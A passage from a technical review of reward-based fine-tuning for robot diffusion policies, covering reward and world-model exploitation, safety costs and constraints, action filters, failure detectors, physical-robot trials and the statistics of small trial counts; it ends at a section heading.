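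The drawer policies trained this way also did better on the physical robot, pulling the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for the original Robometer policies. Their success rate was similar, at 18.3%. Their trials were run after those of the other policies, not interleaved with them.

Control experiments support the explanation. Rendering the images again without moving anything back did not help. In stacking, policies trained that way stacked the decoy in 47 to 91 of 128 attempts. Luo and colleagues also tried withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved more than 1 mm. This rule was far too strict for the drawer task, because the base policy had also nudged another drawer in 85 of its 88 successes. After training with it, the robot succeeded in only 25 of 512 attempts.

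Simpler corrections to the score also failed. One subtracted Robometer's score for "open the top drawer" from its score for "open the middle drawer". This made matters worse, because successes scored even higher under the wrong instruction and usually ranked below wrong-object failures after the subtraction.

The re-rendered reward requires a simulator that can restore and alter a scene, so it can't directly score practice on a physical robot. It also corrects only one kind of error. If a robot levered the middle drawer open with a finger in the gap, putting the other drawers back would not lower its score. The evidence covers two simulated tasks, with one to eight training runs for each reward, and the hardware trials cover only the drawer task. Other tasks may involve mistakes that are harder to label or to remove from an image.

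### Exploiting a general-purpose model

The failure Luo and colleagues found can go unnoticed while the success rate rises. In other cases the reward rises but success doesn't, which is easier to detect if someone measures success independently. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) describes training a simulated robot to fit a nut onto a peg, using a general-purpose vision-language model to detect success. The model often classified the task as complete too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut. The predicted reward kept rising during training, but the robot never completed the task.

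To fix this, they improve the instruction before training begins. A second model proposes new wordings, and the method tests each one on three to ten demonstrations cut off at many different points. It keeps a wording that reduces false reports of success without missing too many real successes. This improved learning on several simulated tasks and let a physical robot learn to put a lid on a pot without a hand-written reward. The negative examples are all unfinished demonstrations. They can correct a judge that counts picking up the nut as success, but none shows the robot completing the action on the wrong object.

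Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, report the same pattern with much larger models. When GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro supplied the reward, policies quickly found behavior that scored highly without accomplishing the task. Schroeder and colleagues trained their own reward model to describe what had changed at each moment of a video before estimating progress. Its training data included attempts they had deliberately spoiled with random movements or reversed footage. Robots learned 24 of 40 tasks with this model's rewards, and fewer than ten with any other model's. The robots started from random behavior without demonstrations, so they had no base policy to keep them near sensible actions. Fine-tuning a diffusion policy starts from demonstrated behavior, but the drawer results show that the policy can still exploit a reward through mistakes it already makes.

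### Exploiting a learned simulator

Errors in a learned simulator can have the same effect as errors in a reward. Some researchers fine-tune policies inside a world model that generates video of what would happen next, because this is cheaper and safer than practice on a real robot. If the model wrongly predicts success, the policy earns reward for an action that would fail in reality. According to *WoVR* (2026), this gets worse during training because prediction errors build up over a long generated video and the changing policy moves into situations that the model's training data didn't cover.

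*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that had to grasp and lift a box. In the world model, the policy learned to move its hand into a lifting pose, and the box would jump into its grasp. In another generated video, the box moved toward the hand while the hand stayed at a distance. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot and used recordings of the results to correct the model. After that, the generated videos no longer contained these errors. The fix requires a real robot to run a policy that is known to be wrong, which is acceptable with a light box but might not be with a heavy or fragile object.

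A policy can exploit a world model's errors and still work on the real robot. *PlayWorld* (2026) fine-tuned diffusion policies in a video model trained on a robot's undirected play. With some of the comparison models, the policies partly collapsed into actions that made no sense in reality but earned high predicted reward. Many of these policies still performed well on the real robot, perhaps because the false predictions had little influence on their actions in situations that really occur. But performance on the real robot declined when fine-tuning went on for too long.

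## Collisions, excessive force and jerky motion

A robot that opens the right drawer may still break something on the way. Drift measures alone can't detect this, because they compare the robot's actions with the demonstrations or the base policy and don't measure how those actions affect its surroundings.

### Unfamiliar and unsafe are different

*CS-Pi* (2026) gives the example of a wine glass beside a drawer that a robot has to open. If no demonstration included a glass, the robot's usual reach for the handle may knock it over. A policy that moves exactly like its base policy has zero KL divergence from it and can still break the glass. A robot that stops halfway or makes a wide detour may be doing something no demonstrator did, but it will probably harm nothing. In *FDPP*, the block-pushing policy had to move away from its base policy to learn to go around a forbidden area.

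In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) ran policies trained only by imitation on a physical arm working close to people. The arm sorted blocks while a person took some of them away, picked a block from a moving hand, and brought a fork to the mouth of a printed face. The policies completed 79% of their attempts, but every attempt broke the safety limits for its task, and on average the arm was outside those limits 56% of the time. Reward training can't explain these violations, since the policies were trained without it.

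### What counts as harm

The simplest measure is collisions, meaning contact the task doesn't call for. Researchers count either the attempts that include a collision or the time steps the robot spends in such contact.

The danger of a collision also depends on how hard the robot hits and what it hits. Römer and colleagues use two rules from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people. Under the stricter rule, the robot must be stopped whenever contact is possible. The other rule allows contact if the robot's kinetic energy stays below a threshold for pain and injury. They set this threshold at 0.265 joules for a hand that is free to move away, 0.014 joules for a hand that the robot could clamp, and 0.001 joules for an eye. For an arm with an effective mass of 3 kg, these limits correspond to speeds of about 42, 10 and 2.6 cm per second.

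Joints also have limits on position, speed and acceleration. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and high jerk makes a robot shake. Römer and colleagues limited each joint to an acceleration of 10 rad/s² and a jerk of 400 rad/s³. At those limits, a joint needs at least 0.05 seconds to go from full acceleration to full braking. A policy that issues 30 commands per second and reverses direction with each one requires a faster change than these limits allow.

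Reward training can make motion less smooth, as it did with the jittery Gaussian policy in Ren and colleagues' furniture test. *RLMM-Flow* (2026), which fine-tunes flow policies for a mobile robot with an arm, describes one way this happens. Critic-driven updates can add corrections that are inconsistent from one moment to the next, which moves the policy away from the coherent motion it learned in behavior cloning.

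Other signs of harm are broken or toppled objects and the number of times a person has to stop the robot. The number of stops is harder to interpret because a cautious supervisor will stop the robot more often and see fewer collisions.

### What success rates leave out

Most of the fine-tuning studies described so far use success rates or returns as their main result, but a success rate can count many attempts that involved collisions. *SafeDojo* (2026) tests a vision-language-action model on simulated household tasks with obstacles near the target object. After PPO training on task reward alone, the model succeeded in 54.1% of attempts but succeeded without a collision in only 39.9%, so about a quarter of its successes involved a collision.

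*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) compared safety before and after reward training. Its simulated robot moves through homes to find and pick up objects. Unsafe events include repeated collisions in tight corners, damage to fragile items near the target, and contact with dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. Each event adds 1 to an attempt's cost. The table compares the imitation policy with FLaRe, a method that fine-tunes that policy for task success alone.

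| Task | Success, imitation | Success, task reward | Cost, imitation | Cost, task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 43% | 82% | 13.5 | 12.4 |
| Pick up an object | 86% | 91% | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Find and pick up | 14% | 61% | 14.0 | 43.4 |

Training on task reward made the robot slightly safer on the two simpler tasks but tripled the cost on the combined one. Part of that increase may be because the robot got further, since a robot that reaches the object has more chances to knock things over. But that can't explain the increase Zhang and colleagues found on tasks the robot almost never completed, where the average cost was 14.6 for the imitation policy and 71.7 after training on task reward. On those tasks, the robot kept colliding with things without making progress.

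These two studies used models that choose among discrete actions or action tokens, so they are only indirect evidence about diffusion policies.

### A diffusion policy that plans paths

*Beyond Imitation* (Sheng, Bai and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned NavDP, a diffusion policy, with a reward that includes a penalty for collisions. NavDP takes color and depth images and a goal position, and generates a path of 24 points for a mobile robot, which a separate controller follows.

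The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), needs no critic. For each observation, the policy generates 16 candidate paths, and each path's advantage is

(its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four candidate paths score 9, 7, 5 and 3 points, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is 2.24, so their advantages are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Training then uses PPO's clipped objective, with probabilities from the last seven of ten denoising steps. A program builds a small map from the current depth image and checks the paths against it, so the robot doesn't have to drive each one.

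A path earns 10 points for ending at the goal and 3 for each meter of progress. It loses up to 5 points for passing through obstacles and up to 1 for passing too close to them, in proportion to the share of its waypoints that do so. It also loses a little for zigzags and long steps. A path that reaches the goal with a quarter of its waypoints inside a wall loses only 1.5 points for that, so it can outscore a collision-free path that stops short. Candidates that reach the goal without touching anything still score highest, if the group contains any.

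Sheng and colleagues limited how much fine-tuning could change the policy by freezing the vision network and the first 11 of 16 decoder layers, which left 6.8% of the parameters to train. They used no KL penalty and say that removing it improved performance, but none of their comparisons includes a run with one. They give better evidence for freezing. When they trained the whole network, average success was no higher than before fine-tuning, and results varied much more between runs.

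Sheng and colleagues say that collisions became less frequent after fine-tuning, but they give no collision rate for the original or the fine-tuned policy. Their evidence is example paths in which the fine-tuned policy keeps its distance from furniture, while the original cuts corners and plans routes through glass walls. Their success rates don't measure the change in collisions, because success in the simulation meant coming within 1.5 m of the goal. On 1,111 tasks in 11 simulated homes absent from reward training, success rose from 52.0% to 58.7%, while DPPO reached 52.7%. In the homes used for training, success rose from 60.1% to 68.7%.

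The physical test is more informative about safety, because any collision ended the trial as a failure. A four-legged robot ran each policy 20 times in a narrow corridor and a cluttered office, with the obstacles rearranged between trials. It succeeded in 10 trials with the original policy and 14 with the fine-tuned one, but with so few trials the difference could easily be chance. The fine-tuned policy sometimes failed by trying to pass under a table that was too low. Its reward training took place entirely in simulation, on a wheeled robot.

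### A budget for unsafe events

A fixed penalty requires someone to decide in advance how much reward a collision is worth. Constrained reinforcement learning instead sets a budget, d, for the average cost per attempt, and looks for the policy with the highest reward that stays within it. The usual method maximizes

reward − λ · (cost − d)

The Lagrange multiplier, λ, is the current price of unsafe behavior. After each batch of attempts, it changes by the rule

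λ ← max( 0, λ + α · (average cost − d) )

where α sets the speed of adjustment. Simsir and Oguz use the same mechanism to limit how far their method shifts the noise. In *SafeDojo*, the cost is the average predicted chance of contact over the 16 riskiest moments of an attempt, d is 0.2 and α is 0.05. If the average cost is 0.5, λ rises by 0.015. If the average cost is 0.1, λ falls by 0.005.

With such small steps, the starting value of λ can matter a great deal. SafeDojo trained for only 20 to 100 updates. On one task, collision-free success was 38% when λ started at 0.1, 58% at 0.2, and 26% at 0.6.

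SafeVLA sets its cost budget at 20% of the level where cost settled when training on task reward alone. This reduced the cost to 1.9 for finding an object, 0.4 for picking one up and 8.1 for the combined task, although Zhang and colleagues also give the last figure as 9.0. Success was slightly higher than with task reward alone on all three tasks. When the robot couldn't complete the task, the average cost was 2.2 instead of 71.7. Training in plain single rooms without the hazards raised the cost of finding an object from 1.9 to 5.0, so the robot apparently has to practice around hazards to learn to avoid them.

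SafeDojo trains a robot policy inside a video world model, so the real robot doesn't have to collide with anything during training. The table compares SafeDojo with other ways of training the same policy, on simulated tasks with obstacles near the target.

| Method | Success | Collision-free success |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 52.1% | 39.0% |
| PPO on task reward | 54.1% | 39.9% |
| World model, task reward only | 60.6% | 44.9% |
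| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% |

The third row is WMPO, an existing method with no safety cost. It completed tasks without a collision almost as often as SafeVLA, so the world model may account for part of SafeDojo's advantage. On a separate set of tasks, with obstacles farther from the target but in the arm's path, SafeDojo and SafeVLA were practically equal, at 49.6% and 49.5%. SafeDojo also had the highest collision-free success on a physical Franka arm, averaging 70% over five tasks, though the number of trials was modest. SafeDojo's labels record only whether contact occurred, not how hard it was.

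A budget limits the average, so it can still allow rare disasters. With a budget of one unsafe event per attempt, a robot could complete 99 attempts safely, cause 100 events in the next, and still meet it. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that limits on expected cost cannot certify individual actions. The robot may also exceed the budget during training, since the multiplier rises only after unsafe events have occurred. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that this method gives little guarantee of safety before training has converged, which is a serious weakness if training happens on a real robot.

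Training favors actions whose cost the critic underestimates, just as it favors actions whose reward a critic overestimates. In one experiment in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), predicted costs fell to about −800, although true costs could only lie between 0 and 100, and the policy's return collapsed. Preventing the critic from predicting negative costs solved that problem, but it could still wrongly predict a cost of zero.

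*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) replaces the running trade-off between task reward and safety with a switch. Its safety critic estimates how unsafe the worst future moment will be, instead of adding up costs. The policy trains only on task reward where the critic predicts that the robot can stay safe, and only to become safer everywhere else. On a reaching task with one obstacle, the average cost was 45.0 without any constraint, 13.4 with SafeVLA and 3.5 with ShieldVLA. The share of attempts that reached the target without a violation was 10%, 34% and 45%, respectively. All the experiments were in simulation.

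### Safety costs for diffusion policies

*How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) trains a diffusion policy using a multiplier and several cost critics. The policy learns from its own attempts, without demonstrations, so this is a different problem from fine-tuning.

*PACT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from diffusion and flow policies trained on demonstrations. It uses no task reward. Its objective is to lower a set of safety costs while keeping the policy close to the base policy in KL divergence. As with a KL-penalized reward, the optimal policy reweights the base policy's actions, here by exp(−λ · cost) for a fixed multiplier λ. This makes costly actions less likely but never impossible. If λ is 3, an action with a cost of 1 becomes 5% as likely as before, relative to an action with no cost.

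PACT uses the slope of the cost function to find which small change to an action would make it safer, and trains the network to adjust its last few denoising steps in that direction. This doesn't require the probability of a finished action. The costs penalize poking an object with the gripper, misalignment and bad rotation. Calculating them requires object positions from the simulator or a 3D vision system, but only during training.

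When Wu and colleagues applied the costs at full strength from the start, the policies lost much of their skill. The early updates pushed the robot into unfamiliar states, and without a task reward it did not learn to recover. Gradually increasing the costs prevented this loss.

Across seven simulated two-armed tasks, an ordinary diffusion policy's success rate rose from 45% to 73%, and the share of attempts that met every safety requirement rose from 41% to 65%. For π₀.₅, the success rate rose from 56% to 81% and the safe share from 37% to 62%. Success improved along with safety partly because a misaligned bottle or block is likely to ruin the task too. On the water-pouring task, PPO raised the safe share from 20% to 31%, and PACT raised it to 64%. On a physical robot, Wu and colleagues report gains of about 36% in both safety and task progress on jobs such as moving an egg and assembling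 a graphics card.

These are the most relevant results for diffusion policies, but more than a third of simulated attempts still broke a safety requirement. The costs are based on geometry, and Wu and colleagues leave contact force to future work. They apply PACT to imitation policies, so the experiments don't show whether it could repair a policy that reward training had made less safe.

### Filters that redirect the robot

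A filter checks actions while the robot is running and changes the ones that would be unsafe. Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which is positive where the robot is safe and zero at the boundary. For the wine glass, h could be the gripper's distance from the glass minus a margin of 3 cm. The filter picks the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

rate of change of h ≥ −κ · h

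so the robot must slow its approach as it gets closer. With κ at 2 per second, the gripper may approach at 20 cm per second when it is 10 cm from the boundary, but only at 2 cm per second when it is 1 cm away.

*VLSA* (2025) argues for such a filter because reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective, and proposes AEGIS, which needs no training. The SafeDojo paper tested AEGIS on its own imitation policy. With obstacles near the target, adding the filter reduced success from 52.1% to 32.4%. The share of successes without collisions rose from 75% to 88%, but the share of all attempts that succeeded without a collision fell from 39.0% to 28.5%. SafeDojo is a competing method, and AEGIS depends on accurate geometry and camera calibration, so a more careful setup might do better.

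Filters can also fail for a reason specific to learned policies, which is that pushing the arm aside may take the robot to a place that no demonstration covers. Römer and colleagues saw this in the block-sorting task, where the barrier function often pushed the arm away from the person and off the demonstrated paths, and the policy struggled to recover. The success rate was 43%, compared with 80% for the method they propose.

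Sun and Song's fine-tuned policy tolerated random disturbances better than its base policy did. Reward training might therefore help a robot recover from a filter's push, particularly if the robot trains with the filter on. But both these tests used imitation policies.

Another option is to steer the action during denoising, using the gradient of a collision penalty at each step. *CS-Pi* explains that this is unreliable because the penalty applies to a finished action, and the method has only the policy's current estimate of one. That estimate is an average over all the actions that could still result, so it can pass through a glass even if every one of those actions would go around it. PACT reduces this problem by applying its penalties only near the end of denoising, when the estimate is close to the final action.

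### Braking along the planned path

The filter that Römer and colleagues propose never changes where the robot goes. It only slows the robot down or stops it, in the following steps:

1. Convert the action chunk into a path with a definite speed at each point, within the joints' speed, acceleration and jerk limits.
2. Calculate everywhere that the robot and nearby objects could be in the next moments, allowing for measurement errors.
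3. Plan a stop along the same path and check that the robot would remain safe throughout.
4. Continue if the check succeeds. Otherwise, carry out the last stop that passed.

The filter repeats the last three steps up to 1,000 times a second. The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so its inputs are the same whether the robot is moving slowly or quickly.

On the tasks with people and the printed face, success was 80% with the filter and 79% without it, and the filter eliminated all safety violations. In simulations with a moving obstacle, success averaged 69% when the filter allowed no contact and 4% with a barrier function. The filter's safety checks barely lowered success, since the same controller achieved 70% with them off. However, a standard controller reached 91%, so converting the commands into joint movements reduced performance, mostly on the precise Square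 task.

The safety guarantee assumes that the system can track every relevant object and that none moves faster than expected. If a stationary obstacle such as the wine glass blocks the robot's path, braking leaves the robot waiting in front of it. Römer and colleagues suggest planning a new path in such cases but leave this to future work.

The filter was tested only on imitation policies. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the policy learned its path, so it should also hold after reward training. The success rate is less certain to carry over. If rewards teach a robot to flick a drawer open, the same movement may fail at half speed.

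### Alarms for unfamiliar behavior

A runtime detector raises an alarm when something seems wrong, without changing the robot's actions. FAIL-Detect, the method in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025), learns a score for how unusual an attempt looks at each moment. It then uses successful attempts to set a band of normal scores, so it needs no examples of failure. The band changes over the course of the task, and an attempt that leaves it triggers the alarm.

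*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) presents Sentinel, which combines two detectors. One measures how much the policy's distribution of actions changes over time, to catch erratic behavior. The other uses a vision-language model to check whether the robot is still making progress, since a robot can move consistently and still achieve nothing, for example by repeating the same movement.

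FAIL-Detect was designed for imitation policies, and fine-tuning could make this kind of detector raise more false alarms or miss more failures. Suppose the scores of successful attempts follow a bell curve, and the threshold gives a false alarm in 5% of them. If fine-tuning teaches the robot a better grasp that raises the average score by one standard deviation, false alarms rise to 26%. Fine-tuning can also hide failures because it often makes actions less varied. A robot that has learned to pull the wrong drawer every time may look steadier than the base policy did.

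Recalibrating the detector on successful attempts by the new policy would correct the false alarms, provided the success labels are correct. If Robometer supplied the labels in the drawer task, the detector could learn to treat pulling the upper drawer as normal. Tayal and Nambi address the same problem by retraining their safety critic throughout fine-tuning so that it keeps up with the changing policy, but they don't compare it with a fixed critic.

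*ActProbe* (2026) describes a detector that predicts failure from the action chunks alone. It also reports using the detector during reward training, where PPO needed 2.9 times fewer interactions. This is evidence that the detector is useful for fine-tuning, but it doesn't show how accurate the alarms remain as the policy changes.

### Soft control and human correction

A low-level controller can limit force whatever the policy commands. A compliant controller makes the arm behave like a spring, so the force it applies is roughly

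stiffness × (commanded position − actual position)

If the stiffness is 500 newtons per meter and the controller never lets the commanded position get more than 2 cm ahead of the arm, a slow push can't exceed about 10 newtons, though a fast impact can exceed that because the arm's momentum adds to the force. The limit works the same way before and after fine-tuning. But less than 1 newton at the rim is enough to tip over a wine glass, so the robot still needs to avoid contact even when its force is limited.

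During practice on a physical robot, a person can also take over before something goes wrong. HIL-SERL, the method in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), trains on demonstrations and corrections made during practice. Like the labels in DAgger, the corrections show the robot what to do in situations its own actions led to.

*ReF-HIL* (2026) builds on this approach. A physical UR5e arm started with 20 successful demonstrations for each of five tasks, including precise assembly and handling soft objects, and then practiced while a person corrected it with a handheld controller. The paper measures both success and the amount of human intervention during learning, and also tests the final policies without help. The unassisted test is necessary because, when a person keeps preventing accidents, no one can tell how many the policy would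 have caused.

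## Trials on physical robots

Most results so far come from simulators, where failed attempts do little harm. Tests on hardware are fewer and smaller, but they show whether the gains hold with real friction, imperfect cameras and objects that break. Some researchers fine-tune a policy in an ordinary simulator and then run it on the robot. Others fine-tune it inside a video model learned from the robot's own recordings, or let the robot itself practice. Simulated practice keeps the policy's worst mistakes from damaging the robot, but the policy can drift toward behavior that works only in simulation. Practice on the robot avoids that mismatch, but risky actions can damage the robot and whatever is near it.

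### Practice in a simulator

In *REFINE-DP*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a diffusion policy that plans the movements of a humanoid robot, the Booster T1. Each action chunk specifies where the hands should go and how fast the body should move. A second learned controller turns these commands into joint positions and keeps the robot balanced. People steered the simulated robot through 50 demonstrations, and scripted planners expanded the collection to 1,000. Fine-tuning in simulation with DPPO and a sparse reward then raised the success rate from 50–70% to more than 90%.

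Gu and colleagues ran 20 trials per task on the physical robot. It picked up a box in 70% of them, carried a box from one table to another in 50%, and opened a door and walked through it in 75%. It sometimes tripped or failed to grip objects. They attribute the gap between simulation and the physical robot to errors in the measured positions of objects, especially when something blocked the view, and to trembling and sliding that the simulator didn't reproduce. To make the robot more accurate, they capped its walking speed at 20 cm per second and its hand speed at 5 cm per second.

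The paper reports no hardware success rate for the base policy, so these trials show how well the fine-tuned policy works but not how much fine-tuning helped. The paper compares the two only by describing their behavior. After missing the door handle, the robot often took small steps closer and tried again when running the fine-tuned policy, but often got stuck when running the base policy.

The simulations showed a kind of drift that success rates don't measure. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned only the planner, it learned to issue excessive commands. The controller followed these less accurately, and the robot exerted large forces and moved jerkily when contact changed unexpectedly. Training the controller along with the planner reduced the error in hand orientation by up to half and hand speed by an average of 15%, compared with the original controller. The success rate was already high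 and didn't improve.

### Practice in a learned video model

*PlayWorld* replaces the simulator with a learned video model. To collect training data, a vision-language model generated small tasks and a robot controlled by a vision-language-action model attempted them, for up to eight hours without supervision. Joint and workspace limits prevented drastic movements. The resulting 30 hours of play included many slips, collisions and missed grasps, which are rare in demonstrations.

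The researchers started with diffusion policies trained on five to ten demonstrations of taking a carrot out of a bowl or folding a towel. They used noise steering inside the video model, starting from 10 to 20 recorded arrangements of the objects. The reward was the increase in a learned estimate of progress. They tested each checkpoint (a saved version of the policy) in 20 trials on the real arm. Success improved by up to 65%, and the robot learned to recover from some errors, for example by scooping. Fine-tuning in a video model trained only on human demonstrations helped less, and success on the real arm declined as the policy exploited that model's false predictions of success.

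A good video model can also help with testing. Across 18 policies, the success rates predicted by the model trained on play had a correlation of 0.88 with the real ones. However, those policies were trained by imitation, not optimized against the model. Fine-tuning a policy inside the model can lead it to exploit the model's errors, so its predicted success rate may be too high. *PlayWorld* recommends using real trials to decide when to stop training.

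### Practice on the robot itself

Wagenmaker and colleagues used noise steering on a Franka arm whose base policy had learned from ten demonstrations of putting a cube in a bowl. After about 40 practice attempts with a sparse reward, the arm succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, up from 2 of 10. RLPD, a method that learns a new policy from demonstrations and practice, succeeded in none of its 10 trials, even when a person corrected it during training.

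They also steered π₀ on a Franka arm. Success at turning on a toaster rose from 5 of 20 trials to 18 of 20 after 80 attempts, and success at putting a spoon on a plate rose from 15 of 20 to 19 of 20 after 65. A smaller arm, the WidowX, used a diffusion policy trained on more than 60,000 recordings of many tasks, and improved at moving an object, closing a drawer and stacking blocks after 100 to 150 attempts per task.

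Sun and Song chose tasks that require precision. Their robot fitted a gear onto a rod with a tolerance of about 1 mm, screwed in a light bulb, and threaded a rubber belt around two pulleys. The base policy for the belt learned from 265 demonstrations, but it often let the belt slip off the first pulley or released it too early. An operator judged the practice attempts, ended those that had clearly failed, and reset the scene. The policy was updated after every ten attempts.

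Sun and Song tested each checkpoint in 30 trials, varying the robot's starting position by about 2 cm and, in the belt task, the assembly board's position by about 10 cm. They report that the fine-tuned policies worked reliably on all three tasks. In one belt attempt they analyzed, the variety of the robot's actions fell most when it moved between the pulleys and seated the belt, the steps where the base policy had tended to fail. This is one of the few measurements of drift on a physical robot, though it covers only the variety of actions.

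The largest set of trials, reported in *RL-100* (Lei, Li and colleagues, 2025), covered eight tasks, including pouring, folding towels and boxes, and loading an orange juicer. Like DPPO, the method applies PPO's clipped objective to the denoising steps. Most of the training used recorded attempts, followed by a shorter period of live practice. For seven tasks, a person pressed a key to mark success. Small penalties for slow and jittery motion discouraged some unwanted drift. The robots learned from 804 demonstrations and about 7,000 practice attempts, which together took just under 100 hours.

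Average success was 68% for the better of two imitation policies, 92% after training on recordings, and 100% after live practice. The 100% figure combines 450 trials of policies with several denoising steps and 550 trials of faster versions that generate an action in one step. Lei and colleagues didn't test the one-step version on removing orange halves from the juicer because they considered it unsafe. The demonstrations for this task already contained sudden jumps in the arm's pose. A policy that stayed close to the demonstrations would have kept these jumps, and the one-step version made them worse.

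*ConRFT* (2025) fine-tunes Octo, a small vision-language-action model, using a policy related to diffusion policies that generates actions in one step. A Franka arm practiced eight tasks for 15 to 90 minutes each, and a learned classifier detected success. An operator took over when the robot collided with something, pushed too hard or got stuck. Training kept a behavior-cloning loss to prevent drastic changes to the policy. In 20 trials per task, average success rose from 39% to 96%, compared with 71% for policy-agnostic RL and 65% for imitating the operator's corrections without a reward.

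Physical Intelligence worked on longer tasks in *π\*0.6* (2025). A critic estimates how many steps remain until success, and the method labels each recorded action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. The model learns to imitate both kinds of action, with the label as an input. When the robot works on its own, the label is always positive. As with weighted regression, an error by the critic can make the model favor a bad recorded action but can't directly introduce an untried one. An optional setting exaggerates the difference between the labels, but the researchers use only moderate values because high ones can push actions to the edge of what the model has learned and make the motion too aggressive.

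A two-armed robot practiced folding T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts, without human corrections. Its success rate passed 90% after the first round, and its successful folds per hour rose by about 50% over both rounds. Each round of box assembly had 600 unassisted attempts and 360 with human corrections. Output fell after the first round but doubled after the second. Practice on the robot more than doubled output and roughly halved failures in making espresso and folding a wider range of laundry.

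Physical Intelligence followed this in March 2026 with a method for the most delicate parts of a task. The method adds an output, called an RL token, to the large model. A small policy trained by reinforcement learning uses this token to control the robot, so the large model doesn't have to be fine-tuned in full. According to Physical Intelligence, minutes to hours of practice made the most precise stages of four tasks up to three times as fast.

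### The results together

| Study | Robot and task | Reward | Practice attempts | Test trials | Success before → after | Drift or unsafe events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Humanoid: pick up box, carry box, open door | Success in simulator | Simulated | 20 per task | Base not reported → 70%, 50%, 75% | Tripping mentioned, not counted |
| *PlayWorld* | Arm: carrot, towel | Learned progress score | In video model | 20 per checkpoint | Up to 65% improvement | Real success fell with prolonged fine-tuning; no unsafe events reported |
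| Wagenmaker and colleagues | Franka: cube | Success, 0 or 1 | About 40 | 10 | 2/10 → 9/10 | None reported |
| Wagenmaker and colleagues | Franka: toaster | Success, 0 or 1 | 80 | 20 | 5/20 → 18/20 | None reported |
| Wagenmaker and colleagues | Franka: spoon | Success, 0 or 1 | 65 | 20 | 15/20 → 19/20 | None reported |
| Sun and Song | UR5 arm: belt, gear, light bulb | Human judgment | Batches of 10 | 30 per checkpoint | Improved to reliable performance | Variety of actions in one belt attempt |
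| Lei and colleagues | Several arms: eight tasks | Human judgment for seven tasks, formula for one | About 7,000 in total | 50 to 250 per policy | 68% → 100% | None counted; one policy untested for safety |
| *ConRFT* | Franka: eight tasks | Learned success classifier | About 80 to 120 in 45 to 60 minutes | 20 per task | 39% → 96% | Rate of human intervention in training |
| *π\*0.6* | Two arms: laundry, espresso, boxes | Human judgment and time taken | 600 for T-shirts and shorts, 1,920 for boxes | Standard errors reported | Above 90% except on varied laundry | Spills and dropped parts count as espresso failures |

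None of these studies reports how far the robot's actions on hardware moved from those of its base policy, or compares accident rates before and after fine-tuning. The closest substitute is the rate of human intervention in *ConRFT*, but that depends on the operator's caution as well as the robot's behavior. Physical Intelligence counts spills as failures in its espresso task, but it counts them together with timeouts, so the robot could spill less often while failing just as much.

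### What the number of trials can show

A success rate from a few trials is a rough estimate. The Wilson interval gives the range of true success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result:

( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. DPPO's furniture test had 16 successes in 20 trials, which gives an interval of 58% to 92%. The table shows the intervals calculated with this formula for the Franka results.

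| Task | Before | 95% interval | After | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | 2/10 | 6–51% | 9/10 | 60–98% |
| Toaster | 5/20 | 11–47% | 18/20 | 70–97% |
| Spoon | 15/20 | 53–89% | 19/20 | 76–99% |

The improvements on the cube and the toaster are too large to be plausibly due to chance. If training had changed nothing, a difference as large as the one on the cube would occur in about one in 180 experiments. A difference as large as the one on the spoon would occur in about one in six, so the spoon trials alone don't establish that the policy improved.

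The intervals for the humanoid's success rates are 48–85% for picking up the box, 30–70% for carrying it and 53–89% for the door. All three lie below the 90% success rate in simulation, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, even with few trials.

Detecting smaller changes takes many more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success rate from 80% to 90%, an experiment needs about 200 trials of each policy, and few laboratories run that many for one task.

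Rare accidents are harder still. If an unsafe event has probability q in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the trials leave plausible:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a robot has no unsafe events in 20 trials, its true rate of unsafe events could still be as high as about 14%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. That limit falls to 5.8% after 50 trials without an unsafe event and to 0.3% after 1,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an unsafe event, or 50 hours of operation if each trial lasts a minute.

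Showing that fine-tuning has made a robot more dangerous can take similar effort. If accidents rose from 2% to 4% of attempts, researchers would need about 1,100 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Counting milder, more frequent events, such as light contact or forces above a threshold, would give more information per trial.

The 1,000 successes of Lei and colleagues in 1,000 trials put a 0.3% limit on the average failure rate across their particular mix of 15 combinations of task and policy. Towel folding accounts for 300 of the trials. The limit does not cover accidents, and any one policy could be less reliable than the average. Most combinations had 50 trials, and a policy that fails 5% of the time would still have an 8% chance of succeeding in all 50.

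Testing many checkpoints and reporting only the best one inflates the reported success rate. Suppose five checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80%, and each gets 30 trials. The highest measured rate among the five will be about 88% on average. Running new trials on the chosen checkpoint removes this bias.

### Making the comparison fair

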